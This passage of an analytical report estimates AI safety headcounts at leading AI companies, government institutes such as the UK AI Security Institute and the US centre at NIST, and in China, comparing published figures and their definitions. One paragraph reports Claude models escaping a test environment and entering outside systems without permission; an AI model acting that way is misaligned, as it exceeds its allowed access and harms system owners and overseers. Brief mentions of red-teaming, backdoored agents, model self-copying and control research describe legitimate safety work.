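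People who avoid the label remain a problem for this method, as for other surveys. Some object to it strongly. Silva, for example, follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement to eugenics. Others, such as an engineer who works on noisy data, may never have thought the term applied to them.

The wording of a survey question can therefore change the count a great deal. Suppose 100 people study how to stop language models from producing harmful text, and 40 of them call it AI safety, 35 call it AI ethics and 25 call it neither. A survey that asks "Do you work on AI safety?" would count 40 of them, and one that asks about "AI safety or ethics" would count 75. A survey that describes the task and asks who does it could count all 100. If it also asked what they call their work, it would show how many people a question using only the label would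 have missed.

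## How many people at the leading AI companies work on safety?

Published figures for OpenAI range from 15 to about 200. McAleese's 2025 list gives the company 15 full-time equivalents in technical work, plus 10 in governance. In 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in court that about 200 people there work on safety. Most of the difference probably comes from which jobs each figure covers, though McAleese's figure is also an outsider's guess, and Kolter's comes from a company that was defending itself in a lawsuit.

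### The published figures

McAleese's technical list has 40 FTE at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 on a Meta team for the safety of very advanced AI. Together these make up 15% of the technical total. A reader on LessWrong was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small. McAleese replied that they might be too low because both companies had been growing quickly.

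McAleese's non-technical list covers companies less evenly. The Leverhulme researcher who disputed that centre's figure also asked why the list included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, and suggested including all of them or none. McAleese agreed to add more companies. The published table now lists 10 FTE each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind but has no row for Anthropic, Meta or xAI. A reader could wrongly conclude that Anthropic has nobody working on governance.

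Kolter gave the figure of 200 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a live blog of the case, Kolter named the groups it covers:

- the safety systems team, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- the preparedness team, which handles the company's framework for severe risks
- the alignment team, which helps to train models in line with human values
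- the model policy team, which writes the specification of how models should behave
- other teams that carry out investigations

In March 2026, Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) roughly estimated the industry's safety staff and concluded that they might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the total at about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

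Mentat estimates that about 200 of the 373 are at OpenAI and two or three are at xAI. That leaves roughly 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, about twice the 80 FTE that McAleese's two lists give them.

| Company | Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2025 | 25 FTE | McAleese: 15 technical, 10 governance |
| OpenAI | 2026 | About 200 people | Kolter: the groups listed above |
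| Anthropic | September 2025 | 40 FTE | McAleese: technical only |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | 40 FTE | McAleese: 30 technical, 10 governance |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | March 2026 | About 170 people | What remains of Olson's total; "safety" undefined |
| xAI | March 2026 | 2 or 3 people | Reported size of the safety team |
| Meta | September 2025 | 5 FTE | McAleese: one team |

The two OpenAI figures for 2026 agree, but both could come from the company, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one. Growth can't explain much of the gap between 25 and 200. Even if OpenAI's safety staff had doubled to 200 after McAleese's count, there would have been about 100 of them in September 2025, four times the 25 on the lists.

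Replacing McAleese's figures for Olson's four companies with Olson's total would raise the worldwide count from 1,104 to about 1,370, and those companies' share of it from about 10% to 27%. But the new total would use a loose definition of safety work for the four companies and a stricter one for many of the other organisations, such as university groups, whose counts don't include the people who block spam on their networks.

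The 3.4% is hard to interpret even if the count is accurate. Mentat notes that a report published three days after Olson's column said OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If OpenAI doubled its total staff and increased its safety staff from 200 to 300, it would have 50% more people working on safety, but their share of the workforce would fall by a quarter. Readers can use the share to judge a company's priorities and the headcount to judge how much work its safety staff can do.

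### Which jobs count as safety?

Mentat objects that Olson's count doesn't define "safety", which can cover jobs as different as alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy. The published figures aren't broken down by job, so the table below uses an invented company with 3,000 employees. It adds one group at a time, starting with the ones most people would include.

| Group | Example of the work | People | Running total |
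|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Finds ways to train a model not to deceive its users | 30 | 30 |
| Interpretability | Works out how a model arrives at an answer | 15 | 45 |
| Evaluations | Tests whether a model could help someone make a weapon | 25 | 70 |
| Red-teaming | Attacks a model to find ways past its safeguards | 15 | 85 |
| Misuse safeguards | Builds filters that block dangerous requests | 45 | 130 |
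| Security | Protects the model from theft and seals off its test environment | 60 | 190 |
| Trust and safety | Investigates customers who use the model for fraud | 110 | 300 |
| Behaviour training | Trains the model to be helpful, honest and polite | 80 | 380 |

The company could truthfully report anything from 30 to 380 people, or 1% to 13% of its staff. McAleese's rule of counting only full-time safety teams would give at least 45. It would give 85 if it included the people who test and attack models.

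McAleese's technical list includes the testers at METR and Apollo Research, so a count of safety researchers at AI companies should include people who do the same job there. Otherwise, a tester who moved from METR to Anthropic would seem to leave the field. It is harder to say whether every tester is a researcher. Someone who designs a new test for deception is, but someone who runs the same test before each release may be closer to what the OECD calls a technician.

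Work on misuse safeguards also combines research and maintenance. The conference tracker from the previous section lists 199 papers under safeguards and 286 under red-teaming, so it counts both subjects as safety research. But much of the work in a company is maintenance. An engineer might spend a month developing a better filter and the rest of the year keeping the existing one from blocking harmless requests, such as help with chemistry homework.

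Security staff used to be easier to leave out of a count of safety workers, since every large company has to protect its computers. AI companies now also have to protect other people's computers from their models. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into outside systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The same security department may therefore include engineers who prevent such cases, which is safety work by any sensible definition, and people who manage staff passwords, which isn't.

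Trust and safety teams deal with abuse of a product, such as fraud or harassment. Social media companies had such teams long before chatbots existed. At AI companies, these teams reduce harm from AI and belong in a broad count of the safety workforce, but most of their work isn't research. Kolter's total includes investigations teams, which may do some trust and safety work.

The staff who shape a model's everyday behaviour are the hardest to count. The tracker has 457 papers on alignment training, its second-largest subject, so an academic who invents a way to make models more honest counts as a safety researcher. A company employee who uses that method to train a product may have a job title that mentions only training, and may spend most of the week improving the model's coding. If the 80 people in the last row spend a quarter of their time on honesty and refusals, they add 20 FTE, bringing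 the company's total to 320 FTE, compared with a headcount of 380.

Kolter's description of OpenAI covers most of these groups, apart from security, which the live blog doesn't mention. It also includes the people who write the rules for a model's behaviour, whom the table leaves out. They need to think about ethics, law and what users want, so a count of technical staff alone would exclude many of them. The 200 is therefore a broad count of safety staff, and the number of safety researchers must be lower.

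### Why outsiders miss company staff

Company researchers can have successful careers without publishing anything, because their employers can use the results directly, whereas a university researcher who never publishes will probably have to find another job. The accord that Mascellino describes, which six companies signed with the White House in September 2026, calls on them to monitor their models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Yet of the 2,328 safety papers in the tracker, only three are mainly about biological risk and 55 are mainly about tests for dangerous capabilities. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen would be dangerous to publish, so the people who do this work may leave almost no public trace.

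Author credits can also hide how many people work on safety. AI companies publish system cards, documents that describe a model and the tests it went through. If a card names only the company as its author, readers can't tell whether ten people or a hundred did the testing. A list of contributors helps, but it may give the same credit to someone who spent a year on the tests and someone who checked one result. It also tends to cover everyone who worked on the model, including many with no role in safety. Employees who could explain who did what may have signed confidentiality agreements that cover unreleased models and internal projects.

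Counts based on team names can mislead when a company reorganises. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people, and its AGI readiness team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most tasks as well as people can. An outsider relying on team pages would have recorded both groups as lost, but Kolter testified that other teams now do some of their research.

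Part of it seems to have been real. Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021, worked on AGI readiness and left in 2024 after the company disbanded the team. She testified in the same case, according to the news site NeuronFeed, that OpenAI was very focused on research at first and became more like a product company. Her account is compatible with Kolter's "some". The total number of safety staff could even have grown while fewer people studied long-term risks, if the company hired more people to build guardrails for its products.

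Counting safety researchers by job title misses some people and wrongly includes others. A "member of technical staff" may spend all year studying deception in language models without it showing on LinkedIn, while a "safety engineer" may work mainly on spam. The OECD advises classifying people by what they do, but this is hard for an outsider when the company doesn't disclose their work.

### What conference papers reveal about companies

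The conference tracker counts a company's papers in two ways. The first assigns each paper to one primary organisation, presumably the one that led the work. By this count, Google DeepMind has 42 papers, behind only MATS with 48 and the Canadian institute Mila with 46. The second includes every paper with at least one author from the company, which gives Google DeepMind 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

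Google DeepMind staff helped to write at least 65 safety papers that another organisation led, or about 61% of the company's total. Many company researchers advise students and fellows or work with former colleagues at universities. Counting only the 42 papers that Google DeepMind led would miss much of this work, but counting all 107 as its own output would give it credit for work done mostly elsewhere.

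The tracker's rules also favour non-commercial organisations in the first measure. The tracker doesn't credit Google DeepMind with a paper that has one Google DeepMind co-author among several academics, but it credited Mila with some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored. It can also count a fellowship as the primary organisation even if the paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements. The tracker's makers say that counting secondary authors would significantly raise Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's shares, so the small lead that MATS and Mila have over Google DeepMind means little.

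Adding the three companies' totals gives 232, but that may count some papers twice, since a paper with authors from both OpenAI and Anthropic appears in both totals. Getting from papers to people is harder still:

people = papers × company authors per paper ÷ papers per company author

If the 107 papers have an average of 1.5 Google DeepMind authors each, and each author worked on three of the papers, the total is about 54 people. With four Google DeepMind authors per paper and 1.5 papers per author, the total would be about 285. Both figures would include people who have since left the company.

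Comparing the paper counts with McAleese's list also suggests that at least one of them is a poor guide to staff numbers. OpenAI has 74 papers and, on the list, 15 technical FTE, or about five papers per FTE. Anthropic has 51 papers and 40 FTE, or about 1.3 papers per FTE. Anthropic's later start explains little of this difference, since the tracker found only 66 safety papers from all organisations before 2022. Anthropic may publish more of its work outside conferences, many of OpenAI's authors may not have been full-time safety staff, or McAleese's estimate for OpenAI may have been much too low.

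Neither measure counts company employees who do safety work but publish no conference papers, such as an engineer who spends five years on misuse filters. A company could double its number of such engineers without changing its paper count, and the count would fall if it moved a researcher from publishable work to internal testing.

### The White House accord and the incentive to relabel

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino describes its four parts. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor should assess the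 controls, and an independent board committee should oversee all of this.

The accord had no deadlines at first. After a meeting in December, the White House announced that the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. The December statement lists SpaceX where the September reports list xAI, another of Musk's companies.

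The new groups, which news reports often call "safety teams", are closer to internal audit in the accord's description. The board committee is supposed to hear from both the teams that run the controls and the internal auditors, so the accord treats these as separate jobs. In the invented company, the people who build misuse filters would run the controls, and the new team would check whether the filters work. That might take some research, but the accord doesn't seem to require any.

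The December statement is less specific. According to the wording quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The published accounts of the accord and the statement don't mention a minimum team size, required qualifications, or any rule that the work must be full time or that the team can't be filled with existing staff.

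A company could therefore probably meet the deadline by giving some of its current employees a new title. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce it.

Suppose each of the six companies forms a team of 20. The safety workforce grows by 120 if they hire everyone from outside the field, but doesn't grow if they transfer everyone from existing safety teams. Transfers could also reduce safety research by up to 120 FTE if those people were researchers before. Anyone who counts company staff in 2027 should find out what the members of these teams were doing in September 2026.

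The effect on growth figures could be largest at companies that earlier counts left out. McAleese's lists don't include Nvidia or xAI, so a new team at either company would look like growth from zero, even if its members had tested models for years in another department.

Companies had reasons to use the label before the accord. Lazzaro (2024) wrote in *Fortune* that growing distrust of OpenAI might be helping competitors such as Anthropic attract researchers. A company that wants to recruit people who care about safety has a reason to describe its jobs as safety jobs. Some of those descriptions will be accurate, and a good reputation can attract people who then do more safety work, but this incentive makes the company's own labels weak evidence of what its employees do.

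Employees can also have an incentive not to describe their work as safety research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly marginalising people who focused mainly on AGI safety and preparedness. An employee who believed that might prefer to present safety research as a way to make products more reliable. A count of job titles could therefore understate the number of safety researchers at a company where safety had low status.

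### Do companies overstate their safety staff, or do outsiders undercount them?

The evidence that outsiders undercount is fairly strong. McAleese acknowledged that the estimates could be too low, and counting only full-time safety teams leaves out part-time contributors. Even if only a quarter of Kolter's 200 people worked on technical safety research, OpenAI would have 50, more than three times McAleese's estimate of 15.

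The case that companies overstate their numbers rests more on incentives. Musk's lawsuit had called OpenAI's safety practices into question, so the company had good reason to present a large number. Kolter could do that without saying anything false, by counting people who work on guardrails, model policy and investigations. Sworn testimony that names the groups is better evidence than a recruitment page, but it doesn't show how many of the 200 do research or how much of their time they spend on safety.

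Mentat links the low share of safety staff to the poor grades that the four companies received for existential safety from the Future of Life Institute, a charity that rates AI companies. The grades can't settle the dispute about numbers, because a company with a large safety team could still earn a poor grade if it had no convincing plan for controlling very advanced AI.

Both complaints can be correct because they concern different groups of people. OpenAI plausibly has 200 people whose jobs are mainly about safety in a broad sense, but it has far fewer alignment researchers. The number who do technical safety research is probably well above 15 and well below 200. Olson's total suggests that Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have about 170 people in the broad group, but it is weaker evidence than Kolter's figure because it comes without a definition or a list of teams.

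Job advertisements could provide a check that doesn't depend on a company's own count of its safety staff. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a collection of databases, includes a daily archive of job postings from Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone could read each job description, decide whether the job involves safety research, safety operations or neither, and multiply each category's share of the postings by the company's total staff, much as Rathinam and Kinoshita did for AI developers. If 24 of 400 postings were for safety research at a company with 5,000 employees, the estimate would be 300 safety researchers.

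That estimate would be too high if the safety teams were growing faster than the rest of the company, since growing teams advertise more. It would be too low if the company filled safety jobs through fellowships or personal contacts without advertising them. But two companies probably have few enough postings for people to read them all, which would avoid classifier errors. Postings also describe the work in more detail than job titles do, so a reader could distinguish an engineer who seals off a model's test environment from one who manages passwords.

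## How many government employees work on AI safety?

About 300 people work at the institutes that the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union and Japan have set up to test advanced AI or study its risks. This total is rough because only the British figure is official, and it covers only technical staff. McAleese's 2025 list gives the British, US and EU institutes a total of 135 full-time equivalents and omits Japan's.

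### What the published figures show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had grown to more than 100 technical staff, according to its parent science department's annual report for the year to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026). McAleese's September 2025 list gives it 50 technical FTE. The institute is unlikely to have doubled its technical staff in about six months, so 50 was probably already too low. Using 100 instead would raise McAleese's technical total from 604 to 654, and the institute's share from 8% to 15%.

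The AI Security Institute's website also mentions policy, operations and strategy teams, but doesn't give their sizes. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that organisations of this kind, including AISI, have six to ten technical staff for every member of support staff. That ratio would mean 10 to 17 support staff at AISI, so McAleese's figure of 25 governance FTE looks reasonable if it includes some of them. AISI then probably has at least 110 to 125 staff in total.

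The evidence for the EU and Japan is much weaker. A personal website, veda.ng, lists 125 people at the European AI Office and about 23 at Japan's institute, and reports that Japan plans to double the size of its institute. Both numbers are second-hand and need checking against official documents. If 125 is right, McAleese's estimate of 50 FTE for the AI Office could still be right, because it covers only the staff McAleese thought worked on safety, and 40% is a plausible share for an office with other duties.

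| Institute | Staff | Technical or research staff | Date | Source | McAleese's 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | At least 110 to 125 (estimate) | More than 100 | March 2026 | DSIT for technical staff | 50 technical, 25 governance |
| US centre | 20 to 40 (estimate) | Most of them | 2026 | Worked out below | 10 governance |
| European AI Office | About 125 | Unknown | 2026 | veda.ng | 50 governance |
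| Japan | About 23 | Unknown | 2026 | veda.ng | Not listed |
| Singapore, South Korea, Canada, India | No firm figure | Unknown | | | Not listed |

McAleese's tables don't include any of the five countries at the bottom. If each of their institutes had 23 staff, as Japan's reportedly does, they would add 115 people, more than McAleese lists for any single organisation. But Japan's figure is a poor guide to the others, because a government can pay universities to do the work and employ almost nobody itself.

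### How big is the American centre?

The American institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

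NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 posts and 82 FTE for the agency's AI programme in fiscal year 2026. Both figures are too high for the centre alone, because the programme also covers AI research and testing in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

The same document allows a rough estimate. NIST asked Congress for $16.05 million to add 34 posts at the centre, or about $472,000 per post once computing, contracts and equipment are included. The centre has had $10 million to $15 million a year to spend, depending on whether a two-year government loan counts. If its existing posts cost as much as the new ones would:

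posts = annual funding ÷ cost per post = $10–15 million ÷ $472,000 ≈ 21 to 32

A comparison with Britain gives a similar answer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Britain's AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, which would put the centre below about 40. The number is therefore probably between 20 and 40, and McAleese's 10 is too low for 2026.

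The figure may have been closer when McAleese made the list. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was about to dismiss all its probationary employees, which would gut the institute. NIST's AI programme had 81 posts that fiscal year but used only 67 full-time equivalents. The number may also have fallen again since the spring of 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes a "tiny" division that has lost staff and has no permanent leader.

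Funding is a poor guide to staff numbers here. Transformer puts AISI's budget at almost six times the American centre's, while ABC News puts it at about eight times, mainly because Transformer includes the loan. Both ratios overstate the difference in staff that Transformer reports. AISI spends some of its £66 million a year on grants to outside researchers, who don't appear in its staff numbers.

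The centre also seems to be misclassified. McAleese classed all 10 FTE as governance, but NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes a research unit with six teams, five of which test or measure AI systems. The sixth handles partnerships and guidelines. Of the 34 posts in the budget request, 29 are for scientists, engineers and other technical specialists, and five are for managers, analysts and administrators. If the existing staff have a similar mix, a centre of 30 people has about 25 technical staff, none of whom appear in McAleese's technical total.

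The 34 are posts that NIST requested, so simply adding them to the list would overcount employees. At the end of September 2026, none of the six teams was hiring. Even if the posts were funded, NIST expected only 25 FTE from them in the first year, because it assumed they would be vacant for a quarter of the time.

### Why government staff are hard to count

It is hard to tell from civil service job titles who works on AI safety. Of the 34 posts NIST has requested for a single centre, only 11 have "AI" in the title and none has "safety". A staff directory search for "AI" would miss the other 23, which include computer scientists, physical scientists, IT specialists and a "Member of Technical Staff".

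People can also do an institute's work without being on its payroll. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits as well as federal jobs. One of the centre's teams takes research associates through a programme of the US National Academies. IFP suggests that the centre could temporarily borrow staff from other agencies, sometimes with the lending agency still paying them. A biologist on loan from the Department of Energy might spend a year testing whether models can help design a pathogen, but appear in the budget as an Energy employee. The centre employs only US citizens, so a foreign scientist who works with it would also be missing from its staff figures.

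Senior people may have two jobs. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that AISI has not been her only focus since then. She still counts as one person in AISI's headcount, but as less than one FTE. If her advice to the prime minister is about AI risks, the time she spends on it belongs under governance.

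A reorganisation can move people out of an institute without changing their work. In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to transfer three senior officials from the American centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a report by The Information. In a centre of 30 people, that would be a 10% cut. A month later, ABC News reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, a change that wouldn't show up in any staff table.

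The next official figure for Britain's AISI may appear in accounts other than DSIT's. DSIT published its annual report in July 2026. By September, the minister for AI belonged to the Cabinet Office and a new department for business, innovation, science and trade, according to the address on *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Someone who looked only for DSIT's next report could wrongly conclude that the government had stopped publishing the number.

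Surveys are unlikely to fill these gaps. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee complained that its request to meet AISI went unconfirmed for almost two months. One delayed meeting proves little about how staff respond to questionnaires, but a survey organiser has far less authority than a committee of MPs. In the United States, ABC News relied on two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff from reprisals. Fear of reprisals may also make staff hesitate to describe their work in a survey.

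The largest uncertainty is about defence and intelligence agencies. The American centre leads unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities under the mandate set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on test methods. Those agencies presumably have their own people running the classified tests, but their names, numbers and results are secret.

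Staff also move between the two kinds of organisation. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A GCHQ analyst who tests whether a model can break into a computer network does much the same work as a member of AISI's cyber team. If the analyst moved to AISI, a public count of AI safety researchers would rise by one.

### Does an official who enforces the law count?

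Unlike the British and American institutes, the European AI Office can enforce rules. Its powers over providers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to veda.ng, and include fines. AISI has no direct regulatory powers, and the American centre tests companies' models under voluntary agreements.

Officials with the same job title may do different kinds of work under the EU's AI Act. Developing a test for whether a model's safeguards meet the Act's requirements is research, while asking a company for documents and deciding whether they comply with the Act is AI governance work but not research.

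The distinction matters most for the EU because its office may have more regulators than researchers. If a fifth of the 125 staff do research, the office adds 25 people to a count of researchers and 125 to a count of everyone in government who works on AI. That 100-person difference is about the size of AISI's entire technical staff. McAleese's figure of 50 falls between the two and fits neither definition well.

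#### Testers who write no papers

Government testers can be researchers even if they never publish. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI staff measured how well models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack takes a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The person who designed that test did research, even if the results went only to ministers. As at the AI companies, staff who only run finished tests are closer to technicians.

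Counts based on papers will miss many of these people, especially in the United States. In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. In August Congressman Khanna (2026) wrote to ask the commerce secretary why the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. NIST also plans to follow new guidance against spending federal money on publishing research results, unless a law requires it or an agency approves it in advance.

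Even before these restrictions, publications would have been a poor guide to the centre's size. NIST's target for 2027 was four published testing reports with its existing budget and eight with the extra $16 million. The 34 new staff would have produced four more reports, or one for every eight or nine people. Much of the rest of their work would presumably have gone into private briefings, feedback to companies and developing new tests.

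Lists of contributors can help find testers who don't write papers. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) names the people who worked on it, and someone could compare those names with the bylines on the institute's academic papers. Names that appear only in the report would include some testers, but probably also editors and policy staff, so each would need checking. Staff whose work is too sensitive to acknowledge publicly would still be missing.

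### What happens when an institute changes its name?

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the new name reflected a clearer and more focused remit. But the institute still studies alignment, ways to control models that may not behave as intended, and whether models could copy themselves without permission. Someone who searched for organisations with "safety" in their names would now miss its more than 100 technical staff, including people who work on subjects that almost every definition of AI safety covers.

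The American centre dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when the commerce secretary directed it more towards national security and foreign AI. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it had continued to test and research the most advanced models, as it had since its creation under the Biden administration.

For others, the mandate may have changed the work. The centre now compares American and foreign models, including their cost efficiency, and one team measures how much AI raises productivity. Its mandate also includes guarding against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome for American companies. These tasks can be useful to the government without being AI safety research. An employee who moved from testing whether models help with biological weapons to comparing the running costs of Chinese models would have left the field while keeping the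 same employer and perhaps the same job title.

Suppose an institute has 30 staff. Eighteen test models for dangerous behaviour and security flaws, and the other 12 write standards or study how businesses use AI. The government then removes "safety" from the institute's name, and a year later moves six of the testers to a project on foreign competition.

| Way of counting | Before the new name | Just after it | After the six testers move |
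|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at institutes with "safety" in the name | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone at institutes that were on the original list | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| People who do AI safety research | 18 | 18 | 12 |

Only the last row shows the real loss of six researchers in the right year. Producing that row requires information about each team. The American centre's careers page describes what its six teams do, but doesn't give their sizes. Someone compiling a list could save that page every year to follow changes in the work, even if the names changed.

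## Why are researchers in China and other non-English-speaking countries missed?

China's share of the world's AI safety work is 4% by one measure and 12% by another. Chinese organisations account for about 45 of the 1,109 FTE in the first version of McAleese's 2025 list. In ETO's data on English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024, 12% of the articles and 16% of the most cited have at least one author at a Chinese organisation.

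Neither percentage comes from a count of people. The 4% depends on which organisations McAleese's web searches found and on a guess at the number of staff at each. The 12% is a share of articles, so it would rise if the same number of Chinese researchers each wrote more. ETO's *Documentation* explains that an article counts once for every country where at least one of its authors works. A paper by one person in Beijing and nine in California therefore adds one article to each country's total.

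The two figures are also based on different definitions. ETO includes general research on reliability, which most of the organisations on McAleese's list don't do. If Chinese researchers do a lot of that work, some of the gap between 4% and 12% comes from the definitions rather than from missing organisations.

### Articles missing from ETO's data

ETO's figure for China may be too low because its database contains relatively few Chinese-language publications. Chinese is the second most common language in academic publishing, but Chinese policies have made it hard for ETO to get data on these publications. ETO therefore limits its analysis to articles with an English title or abstract, and warns that figures on China need special care. An article in Chinese with an English abstract can be included, but only if it is in the database.

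Nobody can tell from ETO's data how many articles are missing. If ETO had missed one article from Chinese organisations for every two it found, their share would be about 17% instead of 12%.

China has also caught up more than the six-year total shows. The annual number of articles from Chinese organisations grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for American ones. If both grew at a steady rate, American organisations contributed to about 2,500 articles in 2024 and Chinese organisations to about 2,100, even though the American total for the whole period is 75% higher. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences are among the top three organisations by number of articles, behind Carnegie Mellon University. Tsinghua contributed to more of the most cited articles than any other organisation.

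### Concordia AI's count of papers and groups

Concordia AI has made a narrower count. Its staff member Ng describes the organization in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. In the latest edition of its report on AI safety in China, released in July 2026, Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). It also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities.

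An increase from 36 to 57 is less reliable than it looks, because monthly totals of this size can easily vary by seven or eight papers by chance, and researchers tend to release papers around conference deadlines. The longer trend is clearer. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, up from six a month over the seven months before that.

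The 2024 edition included papers and preprints that had a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors" and studied frontier models, meaning mostly large general-purpose models or models for scientific research. Concordia AI acknowledged that this left out many safety papers on smaller models. The edition also excluded autonomous weapons and most of AI security, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft. It did include research on models' resistance to attack and on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons.

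These rules are much stricter than ETO's. ETO's growth figures imply about 2,100 articles for 2024, or about 175 a month, which is more than ten times Concordia AI's figure for early that year.

To find the key groups, Concordia AI looked at the last two or three authors listed on each paper, who had probably guided the research. A group qualified if at least one of its members was listed in that position on three or more of the papers. Concordia AI counted 11 groups in 2024, down from 13 in October 2023, because it had tightened its criteria. If the threshold was still three papers in 2026, some of the rise to 28 groups reflects higher output, since a group that went from two papers to four would qualify without hiring anyone.

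The rule identifies research leaders but not their students and staff, so the 28 groups can't be converted directly into a number of people. But they cast doubt on McAleese's figure of 45 FTE. If all 45 belonged to the 28 groups, each group would average 1.6 FTE. The professor and four doctoral students in the imaginary university lab supply 2.2 FTE, even though they all work on safety part time, and a group that regularly publishes on the subject could easily have more people. The 45 FTE also has to cover every other Chinese organisation McAleese listed.

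### Universities, Shanghai AI Lab and state bodies

Most of the groups in the 2024 edition were in Beijing and Shanghai, at universities such as Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Many of their subjects would be familiar to a safety researcher in California. Tsinghua researchers tested whether altered images could fool American chatbots, and Peking University researchers planted hidden weaknesses in AI agents that shop online. Tianjin University's language-processing lab built tests for tendencies such as power-seeking in AI models.

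Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's latest count, according to EconoTimes. One of its test sets covers help with weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Another includes Chinese values such as harmony alongside standard tests for harmful answers. Because the lab also does a lot of work to make AI more capable, counting its whole staff would give far too high a number, but leaving it out would miss one of the country's main employers of safety researchers.

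China's government AI safety work is spread across many bodies. When IAPS reviewed public sources for *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, China had no single counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but several government-linked institutions did similar work. Some of China's leading AI experts later created the China AI Safety and Development Association, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. A list that included both the association and its members' universities could count the same people twice.

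Officials who work on AI safety in China are widely scattered across institutions. For example, the director of Shanghai AI Lab chairs a national working group on AI safety standards, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. The group's vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, the state think tank CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology. A web search for AI safety organisations would probably miss most of these institutions, and an outsider who found them would still have to guess how many of their staff work on AI.

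### How many people work on safety at Chinese companies?

In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. They run an AI safety community in China and have talked to employees of the companies, and students on their courses often work there, so they probably know more than most outsiders. But they were also seeking donations and investment to place their own staff alongside the companies' safety teams, and the case for this is stronger if those teams are small. They don't break the estimate down by company or define "harm reduction".

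Even this low estimate implies that McAleese's figure of 45 for China is too small. Nine companies with 5 to 10 people each would match or exceed it on their own, with 45 to 90 people. Adding 20 university groups at 2.2 FTE each would bring the total to about 90 to 135, without counting Shanghai AI Lab or any state body. Using that range instead of 45 would raise China's share of McAleese's list from 4% to between 8% and 11%, if the figures for other countries stayed the same.

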